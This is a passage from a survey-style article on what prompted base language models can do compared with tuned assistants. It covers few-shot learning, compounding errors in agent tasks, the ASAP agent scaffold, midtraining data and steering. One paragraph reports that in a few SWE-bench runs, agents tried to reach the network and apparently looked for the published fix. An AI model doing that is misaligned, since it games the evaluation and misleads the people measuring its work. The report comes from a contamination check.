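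Fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models when the test strings followed the same rules as the examples. When the researchers changed some of the rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the language closest to the original. Results also varied much more between models with prompting. Mistral-7B was among the best at learning from its prompt and Llama-3.1-8B among the worst, yet in the chat experiments Llama was the model for which prompting beat fine-tuning. How well a model learns an unfamiliar pattern from a prompt is evidently a poor guide to how well a prompt can make it act as an assistant.

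Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, looked at the internal activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on the way to a prediction. The same examples produced different activations in the prompt and in training, especially in the middle layers. The researchers then added a step before fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to reproduce the activations it had when the examples were in its prompt. With four examples, Qwen3-4B-Base had these accuracies:

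| Task | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning after the added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 85.4 | 65.2 | 90.4 |
| Financial sentiment | 63.6 | 67.4 | 78.7 |
| Science questions | 87.7 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| True or false (StrategyQA) | 66.0 | 52.4 | 62.4 |
| News categories | 30.0 | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The added step improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all five tasks and on prompting in four. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore misses something useful that a model does when prompted with the same few examples. The prompted model's confidence also matched its accuracy better than the fine-tuned model's did in four tasks, and equally well in the fifth.

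Gröger and colleagues likewise conclude that the two methods work differently. They found that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal state in nearly the same direction for every input, while the effect of demonstrations depends more on the input. Combining the two can also work better than fine-tuning alone. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 1,012 sentences for translation from English into Efik, a Nigerian language. Putting some of the same sentences in the prompt still improved its translations.

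## Long tasks with tools and feedback

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking an action, reading the result and acting again, often for dozens of steps. Base models do this better than their trouble with chat follow-ups might suggest. In an October 2026 evaluation, the best of six base models fixed more than a third of the real software bugs it was given on a single attempt. The tuned versions of two of these models fixed considerably more, and were much more likely to revise their work after a failed test.

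### How errors build up over many steps

To fix a bug in a program, a model has to find the relevant file, read it, change it, run the tests and use the results to decide what to do next. Each command and its output become part of the context for later steps. An agent may have to build on thirty earlier actions, some of them mistaken, whereas an MT-Bench follow-up builds on one earlier answer.

In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this loop for optimisation problems in areas such as logistics. Their model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and then revises or stops, with at most eight turns. They argue that models trained to answer in one pass don't learn when to test, how to revise or when to stop, so they use reinforcement learning to train their own model directly on these decisions.

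Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks, because the chances of success multiply from step to step, as they do when a request has several constraints. For a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the task length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

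At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing a task falls to one half after about 69 steps, compared with about 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

In practice, accuracy per step doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half its runs.

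The researchers then edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to predict another error after a series of errors. If so, a base model should be at least as vulnerable.

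The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter increasing by only one each time stays correct where this running total fails.

### Separate steps on T-Eval

One result from 2024 seems to favour prompting for work with tools. Huang and colleagues ran Llama 2 on T-Eval and obtained these overall scores out of 100:

| Condition | 7B | 13B | 70B |
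|---|---|---|---|
| Standard URIAL | 28.0 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Best variant from the earlier tests | 30.8 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 8.6 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 21.6 | 27.9 | 42.6 |
| Chat model | 31.1 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

At 70 billion parameters, the base model with its best prompt leads the chat model by 16.6 points. At 7 billion, the chat model is slightly ahead, and at 13 billion, which model leads depends on the prompt.

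*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023), however, tests six abilities with separate questions instead of requiring a model to complete a task. It starts from 553 requests with solutions that people had verified, which take 5.8 tool calls on average, and cuts these solutions into 23,305 questions. In many of the questions, the model reads the correct solution up to some point and supplies only the next piece. A wrong answer doesn't affect the next question, so errors can't build up.

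The 70B scores for the six abilities show where the lead comes from:

| Ability | What the model has to do | Best prompt | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Write a given tool call in the required format | 90.7 | 39.5 |
| Plan | List all the calls that a request needs | 52.3 | 55.8 |
| Reason | Write the next thought | 44.5 | 35.3 |
| Retrieve | Choose the next tool | 58.5 | 39.5 |
| Understand | Fill in the details of the next call | 42.7 | 11.7 |
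| Review | Judge whether a tool's reply achieved the goal | 58.8 | 66.0 |

Formatting accounts for a good part of the chat model's lead, which shrinks from 16.6 to 9.7 points without the Instruct questions. The chat model is also slightly ahead at planning and at judging replies, both of which an agent needs throughout a long task. But Huang and colleagues used only 100 samples, so differences this small may be chance.

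A model can also get the format right and still choose badly. The 70B model fine-tuned on Alpaca scored 98.7 on Instruct but only 2.5 on Retrieve and 3.5 on Understand.

The chat model's score of 41.3 also looks low. Chen and colleagues had measured 53.0 for Llama-2-70B on the full set of questions, using chat versions by default. The prompted base model would beat that score by about 5 points, although the two teams' samples and set-ups differ. The result is decent evidence that a prompted Llama 2 could handle single tool calls, but very weak evidence that it could work as an agent.

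### Running a base model as an agent

Researchers long thought that base models could not complete whole agent tasks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) called testing them on such tasks "not feasible" and instead turned successful runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. In one kind of question, a base model read part of a bug-fixing run and had to write the next command. The best model matched the original command exactly in 30% of cases, though a different command might sometimes have worked too. As in T-Eval, the earlier steps were always correct.

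A year later, many of the same researchers found a way to run the whole task. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, present ASAP, short for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. A scaffold is the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Ordinary scaffolds rely on chat messages and fixed rules for calling tools, which a base model hasn't learned to follow. ASAP presents the task as a log for the model to continue:

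1. **A borrowed opening.** The log begins with the task and the first three steps of a tuned model's attempt at it. These steps may look around the project or open a file, but the researchers checked that they don't reveal the solution.
2. **A thought and an action.** The base model continues under a "Thinking" heading. It writes a short passage of reasoning and then a command between two tags.
3. **The reply.** The scaffold runs the command and adds its output to the log between another pair of tags.
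4. **The end.** Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model submits its work, reaches 30 steps or gets stuck in a loop.

In a typical sequence of steps, the model might search for files with "models" in their name, get two paths back, and open the test file to find out what the program should do.

ASAP also gives the model one hint for each of two common failures. The first time the model submits without changing any code, the scaffold rejects the submission and tells it to edit at least one source file. The first time the model keeps repeating an action, the scaffold suggests a different approach. If the same failure happens again, the run ends.

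The borrowed opening differs from URIAL's demonstrations because it comes from the task that the model has to solve. It therefore teaches the format and may also supply useful information. To measure its effect, the researchers varied its length on 100 software tasks, with three runs each:

| Steps in the opening | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| One | 27.7% | 32.0% |
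| Three | 33.0% | 42.0% |

The opening adds 9 points for Qwen3.5-35B and 14 for MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, but most of the success doesn't depend on it. The researchers limited the openings to three steps because some longer ones contained parts of the correct solution. Replacing the openings with new ones from another tuned model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

The format of the log makes a larger difference. On the same 100 tasks, the success rates on one attempt were:

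| Format | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown only | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML tags only | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown with XML tags | 33.0% | 42.0% |

With JSON, the model must fit everything, including its reasoning, into a rigid structure. The combined format leaves the reasoning as ordinary text and uses tags only to separate actions from replies. Qwen3.5-35B has the same weights in all four rows, so a test that used only JSON would have missed nearly all of its ability as an agent. Earlier failures of base models in standard scaffolds may reflect the format as much as the models.

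### Six base models on three benchmarks

Qin and colleagues ran ASAP on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real faults from open-source software projects, mostly written in Python. The model has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program runs tests to check it. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has varied tasks for a command line, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions that require searching through documents. The researchers adapted two scaffolds for SWE-bench, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Averaged over eight runs, the success rates on one attempt were:

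| Base model | SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 4.0% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 33.0% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 29.4% |

Every model completes some tasks from start to finish, which the team's earlier paper had ruled out. Size explains little of the variation, and what the developers put into pretraining probably matters more. Qwen3.5-9B beats GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, on everything except BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3.5-35B solves more than four times as many SWE-bench tasks as Qwen3-30B, a model of similar size from the previous generation.

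Scores also depend on the scaffold. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raises Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and lowers Qwen3-30B's by 3. The ranking of the six models stays much the same, so ASAP is better for comparing base models than for measuring any one model's exact ability.

An agent with internet access could also look up the published fix. The researchers searched 24,000 SWE-bench runs and found attempts to reach the network in 0.6% of them. The agent seemed to be looking for the solution in only 17 runs. The search can't rule out that some of the fixes were in a model's pretraining data, since the projects are public.

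### Occasional and reliable success

A success rate of 37.7% could mean that a model has a 37.7% chance on every task, or that it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. To tell these apart, Qin and colleagues report Pass@8 and the number of tasks that a model solved in all eight runs. With SWE-agent, the results out of 500 tasks were:

| Base model | Average per run | At least once in eight runs | In all eight runs |
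|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 36 | 115 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37 | 121 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 80 | 207 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 109 | 233 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 171 | 281 | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 189 | 297 | 82 |

MiMo-V2.5 solves 82 of the 500 tasks in all eight attempts, never solves 203, and solves the other 215 some of the time. If it had the same 37.7% chance on every task, it would solve nearly all of them at least once and would be unlikely to solve any of them all eight times ($0.377^8 \approx 0.0004$ per task). On this benchmark, the two weakest models each solve over 100 tasks at least once, but neither solves any task every time.

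Reliability also depends on the scaffold. With OpenHands, the number of tasks Qwen3.5-9B solves every time rises from 16 to 51, while the number it solves at least once rises only from 233 to 277. A better-suited interface mainly makes this model more consistent.

On BrowseComp-Plus, even Gemma4-26B answers 20 questions correctly in all eight runs, and MiMo-V2.5 answers 125. The weak models' inconsistency on SWE-bench is therefore partly due to the type of task.

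### Base and tuned versions compared

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified. The base models ran in ASAP and the tuned ones in the original SWE-agent scaffold. Because of this difference, the researchers present the comparison as a description and not as a measurement of what post-training does. The percentages were:

| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, tuned | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, tuned |
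|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved on one attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Makes a valid change to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Runs tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Makes a valid new change after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submits its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ends with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Changes exactly the right files | 44.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 72.1 |

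The difference in scaffolds probably gives the base models an advantage, since only they receive a borrowed opening and hints. Without the opening, they solved only 24% and 28% of the sample of 100 tasks.

Both base models test their code in most runs, but they are much worse at using the result. After a failed test, the tuned versions are about 30 percentage points more likely to make another valid change, and this gap is almost the same for both models. The gap fits the finding that errors in the context tend to lead to more errors, because a failed test leaves a record of the model's mistake in its context. Even the tuned versions don't make another valid change after about 40% of failed tests.

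The gap in submission rates is even wider for MiMo-V2.5, at 62 points, but these gaps matter less than they seem to because the grader evidently counted correct patches that were never submitted. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B solves 34.2% of the tasks but submits in only 20.6% of its runs, so at least 13.6% of its runs must have contained a correct patch that it never submitted. In ordinary use, someone would have to notice that an unsubmitted patch was finished.

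The two pairs differ in why the tuned version solves more. An empty patch can't succeed, so the success rate is the share of runs with a patch multiplied by the share of those patches that work. For the base version of MiMo-V2.5, this is 65.3% times 57.7%, or 37.7%. If it produced a patch as often as its tuned version, in 98.4% of runs, and the patches worked as often as before, it would solve 56.8% of the tasks, closing about half of the 36-point gap. For Qwen3.5-35B, the same change would close only 4 of 15 points, so most of its gap comes from patches that don't work. These estimates are rough because the tasks on which a model writes no patch may also be harder.

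A closer look at 300 runs of each base model supports this difference. When Qwen3.5-35B wrote a patch, the patch worked 43.6% of the time, and the failures often changed the wrong part of the program or broke something else. MiMo-V2.5's patches worked 63.3% of the time, but the model more often kept searching and reading without ever changing anything. Base models can thus do worse at agent tasks for different reasons, such as editing too soon or searching too long.

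To test how much a little training achieves, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in SWE-agent:

| Model | Base, one attempt | Fine-tuned, one attempt | Base, eight attempts | Fine-tuned, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | 46.6% | 37.6% |
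| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 53.2% |

After fine-tuning, the two weak models score about 12 points higher with one attempt, and they solve more tasks in three attempts than they previously did in eight. Fine-tuning therefore did more than make their occasional successes more consistent, unless ASAP had failed to bring out what they could already do. The stronger models gain only about 3 points. For Qwen3.5-35B, that is about a fifth of the gap to the official tuned version, so closing most of the gap seems to take more than a modest set of examples.

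### Agent behaviour during pretraining

The generation gap between Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B suggests that something in pretraining prepares a model to act as an agent. Qin and colleagues looked for it in a model of their own with 30 billion parameters, which they tested at different points in a five-stage pretraining run. All these checkpoints count as base models, although their training data included instructions from the second stage on. With ASAP on SWE-bench Verified, the success rates at the end of the later stages were:

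| Stage | Training data | Context length in tokens | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality text with questions, answers and instructions | 8,000 | 10.2% |
| 3 | First records of agents at work | 32,000 | 27.3% |
| 4 | More such records | 128,000 | 30.0% |
| 5 | More such records | 256,000 | 30.7% |

The second stage mostly improved how the model used the interface. The share of turns that the scaffold could parse rose from 88.8% to 99.4%, and the share of valid tool calls from 79.8% to 97.1%. But the model still had trouble choosing commands that would help. At the end of that stage, only 36.3% of runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and few of those patches fixed the fault.

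In the third stage, the share of runs with a usable patch rose to 63.9%. The model edited and tested code more often and got stuck in fewer loops. Since the interface was already working almost perfectly, the rise must have come from how the model used it.

These changes barely show up on standard pretraining benchmarks. In the last third of the third stage, the ASAP score rose by 4.4 points, while the average over tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.1. Ordinary pretraining also contributes, since the ASAP score rose by 2.2 points in the last third of the first stage, before training included any agent records.

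The third stage, however, added agent records and quadrupled the context length at the same time. An agent's log can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so Qin and colleagues had to extend the earlier checkpoints' context beyond the length they were trained on, which may have lowered those checkpoints' scores.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, separated the two. They added a training stage of 100 billion tokens between the pretraining and post-training of an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. One version of this stage included records of agents at work and the other didn't, and both used the same context length. After identical fine-tuning, the success rates were:

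| Added stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Long documents about software without agent records barely helped on SWE-bench Verified, while the version with agent records scored 3 points higher. The benefit was larger in unfamiliar settings. Averaged over six scaffolds, the model solved 48.1% of SWE-bench Verified without the added stage, 49.9% with the stage but no agent records, and 59.8% with the records included. The records therefore probably caused a good part of the jump in ASAP's third stage. Their exact share is unknown because Singhal and colleagues compared the models only after fine-tuning. They also ran each comparison only once, and they warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

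Other developers report similar benefits. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), from the same laboratory as ASAP, describes training on 340 billion tokens of agent data before post-training. The model improved significantly within the first 34 billion tokens, and the benefit persisted after matched post-training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues that such data should preserve everything an agent encounters, including its environment's responses.

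It is less clear whether a model should also learn to predict the tools' replies. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes training on 500,000 successful runs without excluding any of the text. When Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict the replies as well as the agent's own turns, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 27.5%, compared with 37.8% when it learned to predict only the agent's turns. They suggest that the replies, often long file listings and test logs, take up capacity the model needs for learning what to do.

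## What a gap shows about training

Tuned assistants beat prompted base models on follow-ups, explicit constraints, single attempts at mathematics and long agent tasks. These gaps in scores are usually not enough to show that post-training added whatever the base model lacked. That would follow if the prompt brought out everything the base model could do, if the assistant differed from its base in only one respect, and if the base model had learned from ordinary text alone, but these conditions rarely hold.

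### A prompt gives a lower bound

Let $s(\kappa)$ be a base model's score with the prompt $\kappa$, and let $A$ be its assistant's score. For any prompt that researchers happen to try,

$$A - s(\kappa) \geq A - \max_{\kappa'} s(\kappa')$$

The left side is the measured gap, and the right side is the gap that would remain with the best possible prompt. On MT-Bench's opening questions, for example, a better prompt than URIAL closed about two thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's gap, so the gap with URIAL can't be the amount that post-training added. A longer search for prompts might or might not close the rest.

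The prompt's format alone can account for most of a score, as it did with the agent logs in ASAP. The best format also differs between model families. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more questions when the prompt had a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 base models did best with no template, answering every question. A study that uses one template for every model may therefore be measuring how well the template suits each family.

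Researchers can reduce this problem by designing tests for base models. *BOSE* (2025) recommends light instructions with examples for open-ended tasks and turns multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank items. These formats made scores more stable during pretraining and more consistent with those of tuned models.

The assistant's score is also only a lower bound on its ability, so a test that handicaps the assistant can make the measured gap too small. The JSON format may have had this effect in the study by Munjal and colleagues.

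### Equal scores from different training

Matching the training examples, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes only one of the differences between a released assistant and its base. Even then, two kinds of training can lead to the same score in different ways.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked at nine pairs of a base model and a "thinking" model, meaning one that post-training has taught to reason at length before answering. They tried to rebuild the thinking model's ability inside the base model:

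1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activations into a few components.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to behave that way when a program adds it to the base model's activations.
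3. They let the base model write, with the thinking model running alongside. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

Three of the thinking models started from Qwen2.5-32B. The percentages correct were:

| Thinking model | Post-training | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, steered base | GSM8K, thinking | MATH500, base | MATH500, steered base | MATH500, thinking |
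|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

The three thinking models score within a point of each other on GSM8K, but steering closes 94% of the gap for the model trained only by reinforcement learning and about 30% for the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base already has, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning adds new ones.

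Across three mathematics tests, the four models trained only by reinforcement learning average about 76% recovery. The paper gives 11% for models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, but that figure seems to include QwQ. The four models trained only by such fine-tuning average 8.5%.

The controls are fairly convincing. Steering usually affected only 5% to 12% of tokens in the model pairs with reinforcement learning, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. But the steered model has the thinking model's guidance at every step, which no prompt can supply. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery might also mean they failed to find the right vectors. All the tests were in mathematics, so the split between the two kinds of training may not hold for conversation or constraints.

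### Instruction data in pretraining

Comparing a base model with an assistant is supposed to show what comes from training on ordinary text and what comes from later training on how to answer. The distinction is less clear for recent base models, because developers often end pretraining with midtraining, a stage that uses a smaller and more selective mixture of data. That mixture can include the same kind of material as post-training.

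AI2's open models are the best-documented cases. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining pool for OLMo 2 includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. AI2's report on the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists these parts of a 100-billion-token midtraining mixture:

| Source | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| FLAN | 5.0% |
| The fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier assistant | 1.1% |
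| Reasoning written by QwQ | 1.87% |
| Reasoning written by Llama Nemotron | 1.25% |
| OpenThoughts2, a collection of reasoning | 1.25% |
| Reasoning written by Gemini | 0.25% |

Though small, the Tülu share comes to 1.45 million documents. Meta fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat models on about 28,000 examples, so base Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 50 times as many examples of assistant behavior as Meta used in that fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is still a base model by the usual definition, because this training comes before post-training.

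Other developers disclose less. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5 models follow instructions well even as base models, and sometimes backtrack and check their work. Instruction data in pretraining would explain this and why these models need no template, but neither observation proves that such data was used. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, write that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. They therefore value davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, and compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the supply.

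Some researchers go further and write the instructions into the main pretraining data. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into questions with answers, about three pairs per document, to make a pretraining set of some 300 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) removes the later training stages. It generates almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and trains small models only on that data. A fifth of the question-and-answer examples contain a refusal, a correction or a hedge instead of a confident answer, so pretraining also trains the models to decline.

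The same team also trained two 600-million-parameter models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, that were otherwise identical to the model pretrained on synthetic data. Neither gave valid multiple-choice answers until the researchers fine-tuned it on about 140,000 examples. Even then, both scored 16 to 17 points lower on multiple-choice tests than the synthetic-data model. That model has no separate assistant version, so its gap is zero by construction, but it still learned to answer questions from examples of question answering.

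A shrinking gap between base and tuned models therefore has at least two explanations. Pretraining on ordinary text may have become better at preparing a model to act as an assistant, or developers may have moved part of the assistant's training earlier. The scores alone can't distinguish them. Qin and colleagues, for instance, tested an agent model throughout pretraining and found the largest jump in the stage that introduced records of agents at work. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing a checkpoint from before midtraining, or by training two versions that differ only in the instruction data.

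### Plausible text and correct answers

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's failure on a reasoning test reveals little about its ability to reason, even if the model has seen no instruction data. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not the text is correct. A textbook may give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...". Grading software that reads only the "C" would record a reasoning error. Chan and colleagues found passages of this kind in OLMo 2's pretraining data, including one about a common mistake with supply and demand.

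They also point out that a model can reach a correct answer without reasoning logically. From "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch," it follows that Sam made dinner. If the second sentence is instead "Sam made dinner," nothing follows about Ann. But a model could complete both texts by finding the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. This rule gives a valid conclusion in the first text and an invalid one in the second.

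To test this, the researchers wrote 7,600 prompts of each type and gave them to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most models usually completed both types as the rule predicts. The few exceptions tended to change the tense or mix up the two events, and they didn't avoid the fallacy either.

The experiment shows that a valid conclusion can come from a shallow pattern, but it included no tuned assistants, so it can't show that post-training fixes the problem. The prompts also ended with "Therefore," without a question about whether anything followed, so any model would be unlikely to withhold a conclusion or express doubt.

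Chan and colleagues call the larger difficulty the instruction-following confound: when a base model gives a wrong answer, nobody knows whether it was attempting a right one. An experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the end of Llama-3-8B's pretraining data, and wrote two questions about each. One asked, for example, which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a second step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a version they had fine-tuned on step-by-step questions that contained no later news:

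| Model | Direct question | Two-step question | Direct, with the event in the prompt | Two-step, with the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 12% | 49% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | not reported | not reported | 58% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on step-by-step questions | 32% | 27% | 86% | 71% |

When the prompt describes the event, the model only has to find the answer to the direct question in the text. The base model still fails half the time, which can hardly be for lack of knowledge or reasoning. On two-step questions, training on LIMA's general examples closes 14 of the 37 points between the base model and the specialised one, although those examples teach nothing about this task. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning helps a model absorb and use new facts. That may be right, but part of the improvement probably comes from the model answering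 the question at all.

Chan and colleagues object that adding demonstrations to the prompt, the natural way to control for this, introduces other confounds, because a model may copy the demonstrations' format or the distribution of their answers. The experiments with mismatched questions and answers support this objection, since base models readily imitated the mismatch.

The steering results of Venhoff and colleagues are the best reply to the position paper. A handful of vectors raised a base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, while random vectors hurt performance. This would be surprising if the model's correct reasoning were only a by-product of word patterns. The base model evidently contains procedures for working out answers, even if it doesn't use them reliably. Pretraining may reward only likely text, but being able to calculate makes it much easier to predict the next line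 of a correct calculation.

Chan and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that steering can make a base model reason, and they regard it as one way to control the confound. They also agree that base models' scores are useful for tracking progress during pretraining. Their warning about failures still holds, and it applies to comparisons with URIAL. Their advice to study reasoning mainly in tuned models makes sense for someone who wants to know how assistants reason, but following it can't show what pretraining supplies.

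### Task complexity

So far, the choice has been between an ability that a base model has and one that training adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace this choice with a quantity: how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

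Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. A low value means the model needs little help. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or small added weights, so the definition measures prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale.

The length includes the program's code and any data it carries, but not the model or standard software libraries. The researchers compress prompts and training examples with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

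They mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage. For Olmo 3, this is before the midtraining mixture with its instruction data. Some of the results were:

| Task | Model | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (150 kilobytes) |
| English to French | Olmo 3 7B | 34.43 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
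| IFEval | All three models | Each model's best | slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |

Without help, the 7B model scored 22.63 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. On GSM8K, none of the three models scored above 29.6% without help, so a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32B model's score by over 40 points. If that program was a prompt with examples, as the shortest programs in the study generally were, its code takes up 3,704 bits, leaving 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, for the compressed prompt.

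The next 6.2 points on GSM8K took about 275 times as many bits as the whole first program, and the best IFEval scores took about 2,300 times as many. In general, prompts scored best among very short programs, fine-tuning on a subset of the examples among medium-length ones, and added weights among the longest.

Pretraining makes the high scores possible. With the same methods, an Olmo 3 7B model with random weights reached a best score of 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

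After post-training, a model needs a much shorter program to perform near its best. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. Afterwards, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. SmolLM3's GSM8K score before post-training levelled off only at 50 billion bits, which is about the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program was essentially a new copy of the model. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

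This drop in complexity required post-training, for which the Olmo 3 developers used about 45 billion tokens. The measure doesn't count this training because the information is now in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that practice on material related to GSM8K and IFEval could also explain part of the drop.

All these lengths are upper bounds. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so researchers can only find a program that works and report its size. If a program of 4,358 bits reaches 72.2%, the complexity at that score is at most 4,358 bits. The 10 million bits for IFEval don't prove that constraints need more information than mathematics, since someone might find a much shorter program.

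### The dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis

The original hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined, so its supporters and critics often test different claims. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. Because accuracy in mathematics kept rising well beyond that point, they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

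Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer by making the target score part of the definition. Their version of the hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough to bring a pretrained model to a high score, though not necessarily to the highest possible one. Slow saturation doesn't contradict this, because gaining the last few points may take far more information than gaining the first forty. Their GSM8K results follow this pattern.

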